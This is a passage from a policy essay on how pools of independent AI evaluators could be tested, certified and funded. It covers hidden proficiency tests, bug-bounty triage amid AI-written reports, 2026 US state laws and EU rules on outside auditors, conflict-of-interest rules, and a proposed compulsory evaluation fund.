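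The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on children's doses and the other on elderly patients, they will find few of the same flaws, even if together they find nearly all of them. The pool should give both teams the same task but choose people with different backgrounds and tools, and treat the result as a rough minimum.

### Tests hidden in routine work

Forensic laboratories have long had to check experts whose mistakes might otherwise go unnoticed. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends a laboratory samples with known answers, such as fingerprints from a known person, and compares the laboratory's conclusions with those answers. Analysts usually know these are tests, so they may take more care than usual or ask a colleague for help.

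A blind test looks like an ordinary case. Houston's public forensic laboratory began adding blind tests to its analysts' normal work in 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues at the laboratory reported in 2020 that analysts had completed 901 blind samples by the end of 2018 and recognised only 51 of them as tests. Blind tests also check the rest of the system, including how staff store the evidence and write the report, but they are hard to arrange because somebody has to make convincing evidence and submit it through the usual channels. A US government survey found that only about 10% of public crime laboratories used blind tests in 2014.

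Hidden tests would be easier to arrange for many AI evaluators, since a fake transcript costs almost nothing to make. The pool could mix 20 answers with known faults into the 200 that the pharmacist grades, and a different 20 into each later assignment. After ten assignments it would have 200 results, enough to estimate her accuracy to within about four or five percentage points if she is right 90% of the time. To test whether she can also find flaws, not just recognise them, the pool could train a fault into a model whose weights anyone can download and ask her to look for problems. It should tell members when they join that some of their work will be a test, though not which parts.

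The "known" answers have to be right, and experts often get them wrong. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, checked the chemistry and biology questions and found published evidence that contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers then had experts review chemistry, biology and health questions, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%. One likely reason for the errors is that the original reviewers didn't have to verify an answer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

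If 18% of the answers to a pool's hidden test questions were wrong, a perfect evaluator would score 82%, while someone who made the same mistakes as the question-writer could score higher. At least two people should therefore work out each answer separately, and evaluators should be able to challenge the answer key. Hidden tests also can't cover questions whose answers nobody knows, such as how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

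### Reproducing and sorting reports

When the pharmacist reports a dangerous answer, someone else has to try to reproduce it on the same version of the chatbot. One failed attempt is very weak evidence against her report. If the prompt produces the answer 5% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail about 36% of the time, and the checker needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. She should report how often the prompt produced the answer, so that the checker knows how many times to try.

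Triage staff then merge duplicates and rank the valid reports by severity. Most reports to Google's bounties don't lead to a confirmed bug in a product, according to Wang and colleagues. A pool that accepts reports from the public will have a similar amount of sorting to do, and AI has greatly increased that work.

One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, had uncovered 81 real ones since 2019. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, about 20% of reports by mid-2025 were AI-written junk and only about 5% described real flaws. Stenberg tried making people declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it, according to LWN, a software news site. Banned users could open a new account the next day. The project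 ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

The junk had disappeared by April 2026, when Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that nearly all reports now involved AI but most were very good, with 15–16% describing confirmed security flaws. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, compared with about two a week in mid-2025. At those rates, its developers went from learning of a real security flaw roughly every ten weeks to learning of one every week. They also had far more to read, and Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

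Curl stopped paying rewards at about the time AI tools improved, so it is hard to know which change got rid of the junk reports. Better tools can't be the whole explanation. In October 2026 Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. But paying doesn't always attract junk. On HackerOne, where many programmes pay, submissions rose 76% in a year while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%.

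Other programmes have closed because they couldn't fix flaws as fast as people found them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in widely used free software, stopped taking submissions in March 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between finding flaws and fixing them had shifted. Node.js, a volunteer-run software project that relied on this money, then ended its own rewards. Intel also suspended its bounty, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* says the company gave no reason, so AI may not have been the cause.

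AI has also made testing much more productive. Stenberg estimated in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in eight to ten months. A pool that banned AI tools would lose many real findings, and curl's experience suggests that it couldn't enforce the ban. It would do better to require a working demonstration with every report, however the tester found the flaw.

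### Filters, fees and automatic triage

Some programmes now make reporting harder. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* says that people must verify their identity before reporting to a bug bounty, which should stop banned users from opening a new account. Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* says that Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, makes people destroy one SOL for each report they want considered for a reward, even if the report turns out to be a duplicate.

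A reporter who cares only about money will be deterred if the fee is larger than the reward multiplied by the chance of getting it. With a $100 fee and a $5,000 reward, such a reporter would stay away if the chance were less than 2%. The fee would also deter a volunteer who had found a real problem and expected no reward. A deposit that the pool returns for any honest report would deter fewer such volunteers.

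AI can do some of the sorting. According to Ng, HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, said in October that AI was triaging 70% of its reports without human involvement. Kakavas writes in *Agents vs. agents* that the software company Elastic built an AI agent that costs about $2 per report and matches human decisions 85% of the time. As with the two pharmacists, the agreement rate can mislead. If people reject 85% of reports, a program that rejected everything would also match them 85% of the time, but it would miss every real flaw. It would be more useful to know what share of valid reports the agent rejects.

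Automatic triage works best for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a prompt works or whether two reports describe the same fault. Judging behaviour is harder. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful patterns in how chatbots treat people, pairs of human annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a reply was too flattering. Three AI judges agreed with the humans much less often, though this question covered only 20 replies. The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

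### Review, appeal and the evaluator's record

An expert who knows neither the pharmacist nor the developer should then review the pharmacist's most serious findings. The expert should rate each finding's severity before seeing her rating, to avoid simply accepting it. After the developer fixes a flaw, someone has to test for it again. TechRadar reports that when security researchers at 1Password had AI write fixes for software flaws, about half of the fixes left at least one way to attack the program.

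The pool also has to check its triage staff's work, since a wrongly rejected report may disappear without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of security teams at large organisations admitted to closing or postponing findings they hadn't fully verified, mainly for lack of time. Yet 57% of those teams said at least three-quarters of the findings they did check were real.

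If the pharmacist thinks that triage staff wrongly rejected her report, she should be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the decision and doesn't work for the developer. Many people won't bother to appeal, so the pool could also recheck a random sample of rejected reports. If 5 out of 100 turn out to be valid, then probably about 5% of all rejected reports describe a real problem.

The pharmacist's record should include her accuracy on hidden cases, how often others can reproduce her findings, and whether she followed her plan or explained why she didn't. The number of flaws she reports shouldn't count in her favour, because a thorough search of a safe model would then count against her. Agreement with colleagues is a poor measure too, since it penalises anyone who notices what the others missed. The developer's opinion of her should have no effect on her later work.

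Requiring a track record can also shut out newcomers. After receiving more than 30 reports in a month, many of them poor, Node.js began requiring a minimum HackerOne score, which is based on a person's past reports. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), new researchers without a score can no longer report through the platform and have to contact the team another way. That saves time, but an evaluator pool relies on new people to notice what its existing members miss. The pool could help newcomers build a record by giving each of them a few small assignments that an experienced member repeats.

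## Registering, certifying and accrediting evaluators

The pharmacist's good record means little to a hospital or regulator that has never heard of the pool she works for. Formal approval by an outside body would let them rely on her work without checking all of it. The body could approve the pharmacist, the pool that sent her, the dosing test she used, or her finished report on one version of the chatbot. But approving one of these doesn't show that the others are good, because a skilled pharmacist can use a poor test and a well-run pool can publish a careless report.

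### What existing standards cover

To certify a person is to find that they meet a stated standard of competence. The international standard ISO/IEC 17024 sets rules for organisations that certify people, such as examining candidates fairly and renewing certificates periodically. Certifying bodies use it for jobs as different as welding and computer security, so it does not specify what an AI evaluator should know.

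Accreditation is a finding by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify. ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for laboratories, including very small ones. A laboratory must show that its methods suit their purpose and must estimate the uncertainty of its results. Its accreditation covers only the kinds of test on an agreed list. This model would suit an organisation that runs fixed tests of what an AI model can do, but it suits red teaming less well because good red teamers change their approach as they go.

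ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. Such an audit can confirm that a company has a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but not that the company decided correctly.

None of these standards includes a method for determining whether a model is dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues point out that other fields review methods separately from the people who use them. Forensic scientists have examined the evidence behind their techniques, and US nuclear regulators want computer models of reactor accidents compared with experimental data. An equivalent for AI might check whether models that score well on a hacking test are also good at breaking into realistic networks. Without such checks, a certificate might only show that someone can run a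 test correctly, even if the test doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

Approval of a single assessment should expire soonest. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a system shouldn't carry over to the next version or to a different group of users. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that a new certificate for AI agents requires fresh technical tests every quarter. Even quarterly tests may be too infrequent for the leading developers, who release a new model about every two months on average.

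### New state laws

Several US states passed laws in 2026 that recognise outside evaluators or require developers to hire them. Only some of these laws allow a person working alone to be the evaluator.

| Measure | Main dates | Whom the government approves | Could an individual qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Yes on the wording, but with difficulty |
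| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Nobody, since it only keeps a register | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Nobody, since the developer picks the auditor | Probably not alone |
| Connecticut pilot | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 | Up to five organisations | Very unlikely |

California's SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows an AI auditor to be "a person" as well as a company, university or nonprofit. It defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The law sets a 2028 deadline for the state agency to write the designation criteria, which Kalkar and colleagues mistakenly describe as the deadline for organisations to be designated.

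A lone evaluator would find the application hard because she would have to propose her own benchmarks and methods, keep her systems secure, and report to the agency and the legislature every year. A pool of evaluators would have a better chance, because the agency must consider whether an applicant employs or "otherwise" engages people with enough technical expertise. That wording seems to allow an organisation made up mostly of freelancers.

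No developer has to use an IVO, however. An early draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gave developers a strong reason to. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Lawmakers dropped that presumption, and under the final law an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for an audit than under the draft, but also less to gain from finding a lenient auditor.

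AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with California law. A volunteer who tricks a chatbot into giving bad medical advice is probably not doing a covered audit, so she wouldn't have to register.

To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists any certificates she holds, describes her services in up to 500 words and submits her standard procedure. The law requires no exam or minimum experience, although the agency can add standards of competence later. Registered auditors must keep their records for ten years, which is easier for a firm than for someone who does two audits a year.

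The register should make bad auditors easier to remove, because members of the public can report misconduct to the agency. But it doesn't identify good ones. The law requires auditors to put their registration number on every advertisement, and customers could easily mistake the number for a sign of quality. The agency must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement, but many customers will see only the advertisement.

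Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. A pool that has contracts with fifty such experts might meet that test, but it is unclear whether one expert working alone would.

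The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, for example by publishing a safety framework and reporting on its risks, but doesn't have to test the model. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises and forbid note-taking. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit, which would at least let readers look up their qualifications.

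Connecticut's pilot comes closest to approving methods as well as organisations. Under Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own risk standards, although Kalkar and colleagues say that the state sets them. The applicant must define an acceptable level of risk, explain how to measure it and set a target. It also needs a governance structure and procedures for continuous monitoring, which would be too much for most individuals, and the pilot has only five places.

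The state can withdraw an organisation's approval if a model the organisation verified later causes the kind of harm the checks were meant to prevent, and the harm exposes a serious weakness in those checks. Few schemes tie approval to real-world outcomes in this way. But the state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, and rare disasters will probably not have happened by then even if the checks are poor.

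Other states are moving more slowly. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, according to Fathom, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an organisation's methods became obsolete.

Congress hasn't passed a law on this. Kalkar and colleagues describe two proposals, both of which would have IVOs check the largest developers for catastrophic risk twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would license IVOs through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would license them mainly through CAISI, protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws. Both proposals would license organisations, so most freelancers would probably have to take part as members or contractors of one.

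### Individual experts in the European Union

The EU has a clearer legal route for individuals. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model on its behalf. The Commission can do this to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check whether a developer is complying with the law when the developer's documents aren't enough. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, so the expert wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

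Some of these experts may come from a scientific panel that advises the Commission's AI Office. Panel members must have up-to-date expertise in AI and be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. They can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. The Commission advertised in 2025 for up to 60 members.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of their use. The independence requirement could also make recruitment hard. An academic with a research grant from an AI company might not qualify, even if she knows more about its models than anyone else outside the company.

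### The White House Accord

The heads of several AI companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 29 September 2026).

The accord calls for developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether those controls work. According to Desai, an independent committee of each company's board is meant to oversee the findings and the response to them.

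Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep their promise, one through months of testing by specialists and the other through a brief review of its controls by a firm that helped design them. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work.

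Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so rules like these would probably bring it business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another professional auditor, makes a similar case, arguing that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The lack of a definition is a real problem, and selling audits doesn't make either critic wrong, but their interests are a good reason to be careful about the remedy. A rule that only accredited firms may audit would exclude nearly every freelancer, including some who are better than those firms at finding dangerous behaviour. Desai acknowledges that experience in auditing doesn't automatically qualify someone to assess every part of an AI system.

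### A certificate for evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential for individuals. Evaluators would renew it periodically and could specialise in a sector or region. The issuing body would itself need accreditation. An organisation could become an IVO only if its staff held current certificates. Evaluators would prove their skill partly through proficiency tests, including test cases hidden in their normal work.

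A separate body would approve IVOs only for particular categories of work. An organisation that is good at assessing AI tutors for schools, for example, wouldn't automatically be allowed to test whether a model can hack into companies. If a job needed several kinds of expertise, organisations could work together as long as one of them remained accountable.

The same body would regularly review a random sample of finished assessments, plus those with the highest stakes and those that had drawn credible complaints. It could accept an assessment, ask for corrections or find it materially deficient. An IVO that had drawn conclusions without enough evidence would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. One with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments while the body reconsidered its approval.

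One-person consultancies could take part. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a small IVO might need only detailed written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations, while a large one would need a compliance team. Kalkar and Chowdhury also have some stake in the outcome, since they work for Humane Intelligence, which runs AI evaluations.

They suggest modelling the certificate on the International Association of Privacy Professionals' certificate in AI governance, which is based on a multiple-choice exam. Such an exam might suit someone who reviews a company's policies, but it would be a poor way to choose red teamers, because recognising the right answer is much easier than finding a flaw that nobody has described.

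### How security testers and volunteers do it

Computer security has better examples, such as the well-known OSCP certificate. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into computers on a test network, then another 24 to write a report. In an AI version, candidates could get a model with several hidden faults, find as many as they can, explain how serious each is and list what they didn't have time to test.

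Security schemes often approve people and organisations separately. CREST, an international nonprofit, accredits testing companies and certifies individual testers. The UK government's CHECK scheme approves companies to test public-sector networks, but the testers also need qualifications. Approving both protects clients from a company that wins a contract on its reputation and then sends its least experienced staff.

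EU rules for the most demanding security tests at banks are more flexible. They accept outside testers who have a certificate or follow a formal code of conduct, but also require professional insurance. A freelancer might struggle to afford that insurance, but a pool could buy one policy for all its members.

ForHumanity, a nonprofit founded in 2016, is the nearest thing to a volunteer version. Its volunteers write detailed criteria for auditing AI systems, including criteria based on EU data-protection law and the AI Act. Each criterion is meant to have a yes-or-no answer, so that different auditors reach the same result. ForHumanity also runs courses and exams for people who want to become certified auditors. Kalkar and colleagues overstate the gap when they say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, though their claim is closer to the truth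 for people who test models for dangerous abilities.

ForHumanity is good evidence that volunteers will do slow, technical work on rules, which seems at least as tedious as reading transcripts. It is much weaker evidence that the resulting audits are good. A yes-or-no criterion can establish whether a company has an ethics committee, but not whether the committee would ever stop a release. ForHumanity also teaches the candidates it examines, which ISO/IEC 17024 treats as a threat to impartiality that a certifying body must manage.

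### Whether credentials would do more harm than good

Certificates don't guarantee honest or careful work. Gujarat's pollution auditors had to be certified, yet many seem to have invented their readings. Training can help, though. Among the supply-chain inspectors, auditing courses seemed to matter more than graduate degrees, so a short, practical course may be more useful than a general qualification.

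The cost of a credential falls hardest on people who evaluate only occasionally. Suppose a certificate costs $2,000 and lasts two years. Someone who does 100 assignments in that time pays $20 for each. A pharmacist who does eight, at $500 each, spends half of the $4,000 she earns on the certificate, not counting study time. She may well decide not to get certified, and the pool of evaluators would lose someone who notices things its security researchers don't.

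Teaching all evaluators the same syllabus could also make their mistakes more alike. If shared training raised the correlation between fifty evaluators' errors from 0.2 to 0.3, the group would be worth 3.2 independent evaluators instead of 4.6. To compensate, the training would have to make each person's typical error about 17% smaller. Good training might easily do that, but an exam that mainly rewards memorising approved methods might not.

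Kalkar and colleagues note that today's evaluators often share friends and ideas about risk with staff at the leading AI companies. If that small group writes the first exam, people who think the same way will find it easier. A pharmacist whose job would be to check drug doses might fail for not knowing the usual theories about how an AI could escape human control.

Exams and audits also tend to favour things that are easy to check. An auditor can confirm that a company paid for 100 hours of red teaming, but will find it much harder to judge whether the red teamers were any good. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation could become a business of selling streamlined checklists.

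Kalkar and colleagues propose introducing requirements in stages. For now, an IVO would have to show technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality control. Once validated methods exist, it would have to use them too. This seems better than waiting for those methods, because developers are already hiring auditors under the accord and somebody will have to decide which ones to trust.

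Narrow approvals would also limit the damage from a bad exam. If the exam for checking medical advice turned out to be useless, approvals for testing hacking abilities would still be valid. But each category needs its own examiners, and some may have only twenty qualified people in the world, who would end up examining their friends. In fields that small, it may be better to have outsiders review samples of each person's past work than to write an exam.

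Some tasks don't need a credential. The pool can check a dangerous prompt by running it again, whatever the tester's qualifications, but when she reports that a long search found nothing, it has to trust that she knew how to look. Credentials are most useful for negative results like this, for judgements about how serious a risk is, and for work that involves secrets or dangerous models. Computer security already works in roughly this way. Almost anyone can take part in a bug bounty, while the people whom banks and governments let into their networks face stricter rules.

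## Rules on conflicts of interest, funding and assignment

A certificate can show that the pharmacist knows how to test a chatbot, but not whether she has a reason to want a particular result. An evaluator pool needs rules about her personal interests, such as shares and friendships, and about who pays her and who picks her for the job. The Gujarat trial and the history of credit ratings suggest that payment and selection matter at least as much as personal interests.

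### What an individual might have at stake

A pool can deal with a conflict of interest in four main ways. It can require the evaluator to disclose it, keep her off the assignment (recusal), impose a waiting period between working for the developer and evaluating it, or put her on a team with people whose interests or opinions differ from hers. No experiment has compared these remedies on AI evaluators, so the choices in this table rest on judgement.

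| What she has at stake | Most suitable remedy | What the pool loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | Recusal, or a minor role if few others have her skills | Many former employees, who know the systems best |
| Other paid work for the developer | Recusal during the work and for some months afterwards | Specialists who live on consulting |
| Hopes of a job there | A waiting period after long or important assignments | People early in their careers |
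| Work for a rival | Recusal from confidential work, disclosure for tests of public products | Some of the few people who understand leading models |
| Friends at the developer | Disclosure, with recusal for partners, relatives and close friends | Little, unless the rule also covers acquaintances |
| Free access to models | The pool pays for access instead | Money, but no expertise |
| A reputation built on alarming findings | A mixed team, and a repeat test by someone else | Extra hours |
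| Fixed views on AI risk | A mixed team | Extra hours and some long arguments |

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule, and Charnock and colleagues consider it particularly important because so few people have the right expertise. But the research on auditors gave some reason to think that disclosing a conflict doesn't remove the bias and might even increase it. A declaration is therefore more useful if it goes to someone who can change the assignment. Similarly, US audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence and discuss its possible effects with the client, both before taking the client on and every year after that.

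Strict recusal can rule out many of the qualified evaluators in a small field. Suppose only 20 members of a pool can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus. Six own shares in the developer, and five others have worked for it or a rival in the past year. Excluding all eleven leaves nine people, some of whom will be busy.

Waiting periods have to be long to change what someone gains by pleasing a future employer. The freelancer in the earlier model softened her report, at an average cost of $5,000, because a harsh one would have cost her $7,500 on average by cutting her chance of a job worth an extra $150,000 by five percentage points. Suppose the job would pay an extra $50,000 a year for the three years before she retires. A one-year wait would cut its value to her to $100,000, so a harsh report would cost her $5,000 on average, the same as a soft one. With a two-year wait,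 a harsh report would cost her only $2,500, so she would do better by being frank.

Few people would agree to turn down a developer's job offers for two years in exchange for a week of testing. Long waiting periods make more sense for embedded evaluators, who spend months with the people who might hire them. For short assignments, a pool could forbid evaluators to discuss a job with the developer until the final report is out, though this wouldn't stop them from hoping for one.

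A reputation can bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone famous for warning about AI, for example, may get more attention for an alarming result than for a reassuring one. But Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* counts reputation as a safeguard, because well-known experts who put their names to their work have a lot to lose by giving in to pressure. Forum AI has an interest in this argument because it is describing its own expert pool, but both effects are plausible. A public reputation probably protects better against secret pressure from a developer than against the expert's wish to see their earlier views confirmed.

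Evaluators' fixed views about AI are the hardest conflict to manage. Kalkar and colleagues accept that every evaluator has opinions about AI and ask only that these don't decide the findings in advance. They say more research is needed on how to detect such conflicts. A pool could ask each evaluator to predict the results before testing, then check how often her findings match her predictions. If they match much more often than they do for colleagues testing the same systems, she may be seeing what she expects to see, although she could also just be good at predicting.

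Teams with mixed views help only if their members are willing to change their minds. Forum AI warns against focusing on equal numbers from each side, because members' ability to understand views they don't share matters more. A team of three people who expect catastrophe and three who think the danger is invented might fail to agree and end up writing two separate reports.

### What existing rules require

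Under the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, people should not evaluate a company if they, or an immediate family member, own shares in it directly. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this rule. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose other possible conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer.

Brundage and colleagues would be less strict. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the audited company, but let other team members own them if they disclose it. They note that many experts on leading AI models have such shares, and that former employees of a private company can't easily sell theirs at short notice. Someone who has just left the company could also answer a narrow technical question without leading the audit. Of the 20 virus specialists in the example, any of the nine without conflicts could lead, and the other eleven could still help.

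The lead auditor could become a front for a colleague who owns shares and does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. For a pool, the AEF-1 rule seems better wherever there are plenty of qualified people, as there would be for testing medical advice. The looser rule is more useful for virus work, where fewer people are qualified.

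Neither rule deals fully with indirect holdings. Someone with a pension probably owns a tiny part of several AI developers through a fund, so a ban on indirect holdings would exclude almost everyone. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to disclose indirect conflicts, but say that unusual cases need more detailed standards.

US financial auditing has a numerical limit on ownership, but it would be useless for freelance AI evaluators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. Under PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, an audit firm loses its independence if its professional staff and their families, acting together, own more than 5% of a client. People working on the audit itself face tighter limits. A 5% stake in a developer worth $500 billion would be worth $25 billion, which a freelance evaluator is unlikely to have.

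Limits on income from one client are also hard to apply to individuals. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A freelancer would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15% of her income, and ten to keep each at 10%. There are barely that many leading AI developers. If a pool pays her from a common fund, no developer is her client, but she depends on the pool.

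The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the US passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, bars auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions from it in consulting fees. The Act restricts these services because they could be worth more than the audit or leave auditors checking their own work. By the same logic, Kalkar and colleagues say that IVOs shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

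This would bar the pharmacist who found dangerous dosing advice in June from accepting $20,000 to help fix it in July. The developer would lose the help of the person who understands the problem best, though she could still put her recommendations in the report. A ban on selling services to the developer might not cover some commercial ties, such as Accenture's sales of a product that runs on Claude.

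These rules are still developing. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss how independent and qualified an outside organisation should be to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models.

### A compulsory fund

Even an evaluator with no shares and no friends at the developer has a conflict if the developer picks and pays her. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund to prevent this. It would work as follows:

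1. A law makes AI companies pay evaluation fees in advance. The fees depend on how much work the company's models will need and how complex it is, and a publicly accountable body approves the fund's budget.
2. A separate administrator collects the money. It sits within the body that licenses IVOs but has its own governance, in which neither AI companies nor IVOs have any role.
3. The administrator invites bids for each assessment. Every bidder submits a plan of what it will test and how. A committee first rejects plans that are technically weak, insecure or poorly staffed, and compares prices only among the rest.
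4. If several bidders qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a further competition under published rules. The company can object to an evaluator who has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO has collected its data, handed over its evidence and submitted its final assessment. Evaluators receive no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
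6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators can veto this work.

The administrator wouldn't see the findings. It only needs to know that the work is complete and followed the plan, and Kalkar and colleagues think seeing the results could make it less impartial. Part of the fund would support training, new methods and newcomers, so that the same few organisations don't win every assignment.

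The rule against paying more for failures would exclude bug bounties from these assessments, although a pool could still run them separately.

The fund has only partial precedents. US public companies must pay fees to the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews of their products, but the reviewers work for the government. Gujarat's trial came closer to the whole design, though it had no bidding.

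### One assignment from declaration to publication

Kalkar and colleagues wrote these rules mainly for organisations, but a pool of evaluators could become an IVO and apply similar rules to its members. Suppose the pool wins a contract to assess dosing advice from a new version of a health chatbot and has to choose members to do the work.

The pool first asks its 60 members with medical expertise to update their declarations. Ten own shares in the developer or have a close relative who does, and the pool excludes them. Another six have worked for the developer in the past year. They can't test the chatbot, but one of them later explains how to read its logs.

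Open bidding would waste freelancers' time, since ten people who each spent eight hours on a plan for a 40-hour job would together spend twice as long bidding as the winner spent testing. The pool instead draws three names at random from the remaining 44, in this case the pharmacist, a children's doctor and a statistician, and pays each for a day's work on a plan. A committee compares the plans without knowing who wrote them and chooses the pharmacist's, which has 2,000 planned questions and ten hours for following up anything odd.

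The pharmacist has declared that her pension fund owns some of the developer's shares and that a former classmate works there. The pool decides neither disqualifies her, but will print both facts in the report. The developer then objects that she once wrote an article calling medical chatbots reckless. The committee doesn't think an article proves she would ignore the evidence, so it keeps her and adds a doctor who has publicly defended such chatbots. The two grade the answers separately before comparing grades.

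The pharmacist earns $6,000 for leading the work, however many dangerous answers she finds. She gets $1,500 when the conversations are complete, $2,500 when she hands over the evidence and $2,000 for the final report. If she departs from her plan, she has to record why.

The team agrees that 14 of the 2,000 answers are dangerous. The developer suspects that a temporary fault caused them, so another pharmacist, paid from the reserve and chosen by neither side, tries the same prompts repeatedly. She reproduces 12 of the 14. The first pharmacist couldn't have stopped this check, even though it might have embarrassed her.

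Before publication, the developer has ten working days to correct factual mistakes and ask for cuts. It asks to remove the exact wording of a safety filter and a comparison showing that the previous version gave fewer dangerous answers. The pool removes the filter's wording and marks the cut, but keeps the comparison because it is only unflattering. The pool publishes its report on the same day as the developer's, as SecureBio does to stop others from taking its findings out of context. Like SecureBio, it will publish a correction if it later finds a mistake.

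Kalkar and colleagues would give full findings to the company, the oversight body, regulators and courts. The public would get only a statement about the assessment and anonymous results combined from many assessments. That protects trade secrets, but a parent couldn't find out which chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a medicine. For a consumer product, the pool should insist on publishing findings under the product's name.

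After publication, the pharmacist can't take paid work from the developer for six months, and someone else leads its next assessment. The pool loses some of what she learned about the chatbot, but can recover part of that by having her brief her successor for an hour.

### Where the fund could go wrong

Companies wouldn't govern the administrator, but they could still influence it. A handful of them would provide most of its money, and Kalkar and colleagues would let them give technical advice on what each call for bids should ask. A company could use that advice to narrow the question, so it may not need to choose the evaluator to influence the result. The administrator should therefore publish all the advice it receives from companies. The committee's experts would probably come from the same small field as everyone else involved, so the committee should also include experts from areas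 such as medicine and consumer protection.

A fund would also make every evaluator depend on the same source of pay, so a freelancer would lose the protection of having several clients. If she offended the fund's national administrator, she could lose all her work. Choosing evaluators at random would protect her better than letting a committee choose them, as would a right to appeal to somebody outside the fund.

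Delay is a more immediate problem. Suppose bidders take two weeks to write plans, the committee takes one week to compare them, the developer has another week to object, and security checks take two more. Testing would begin six weeks after the call for bids, when the developer might be almost ready to replace the model. A pool could avoid most of this delay by vetting its members and preparing plans for routine questions before it knows which model is next.

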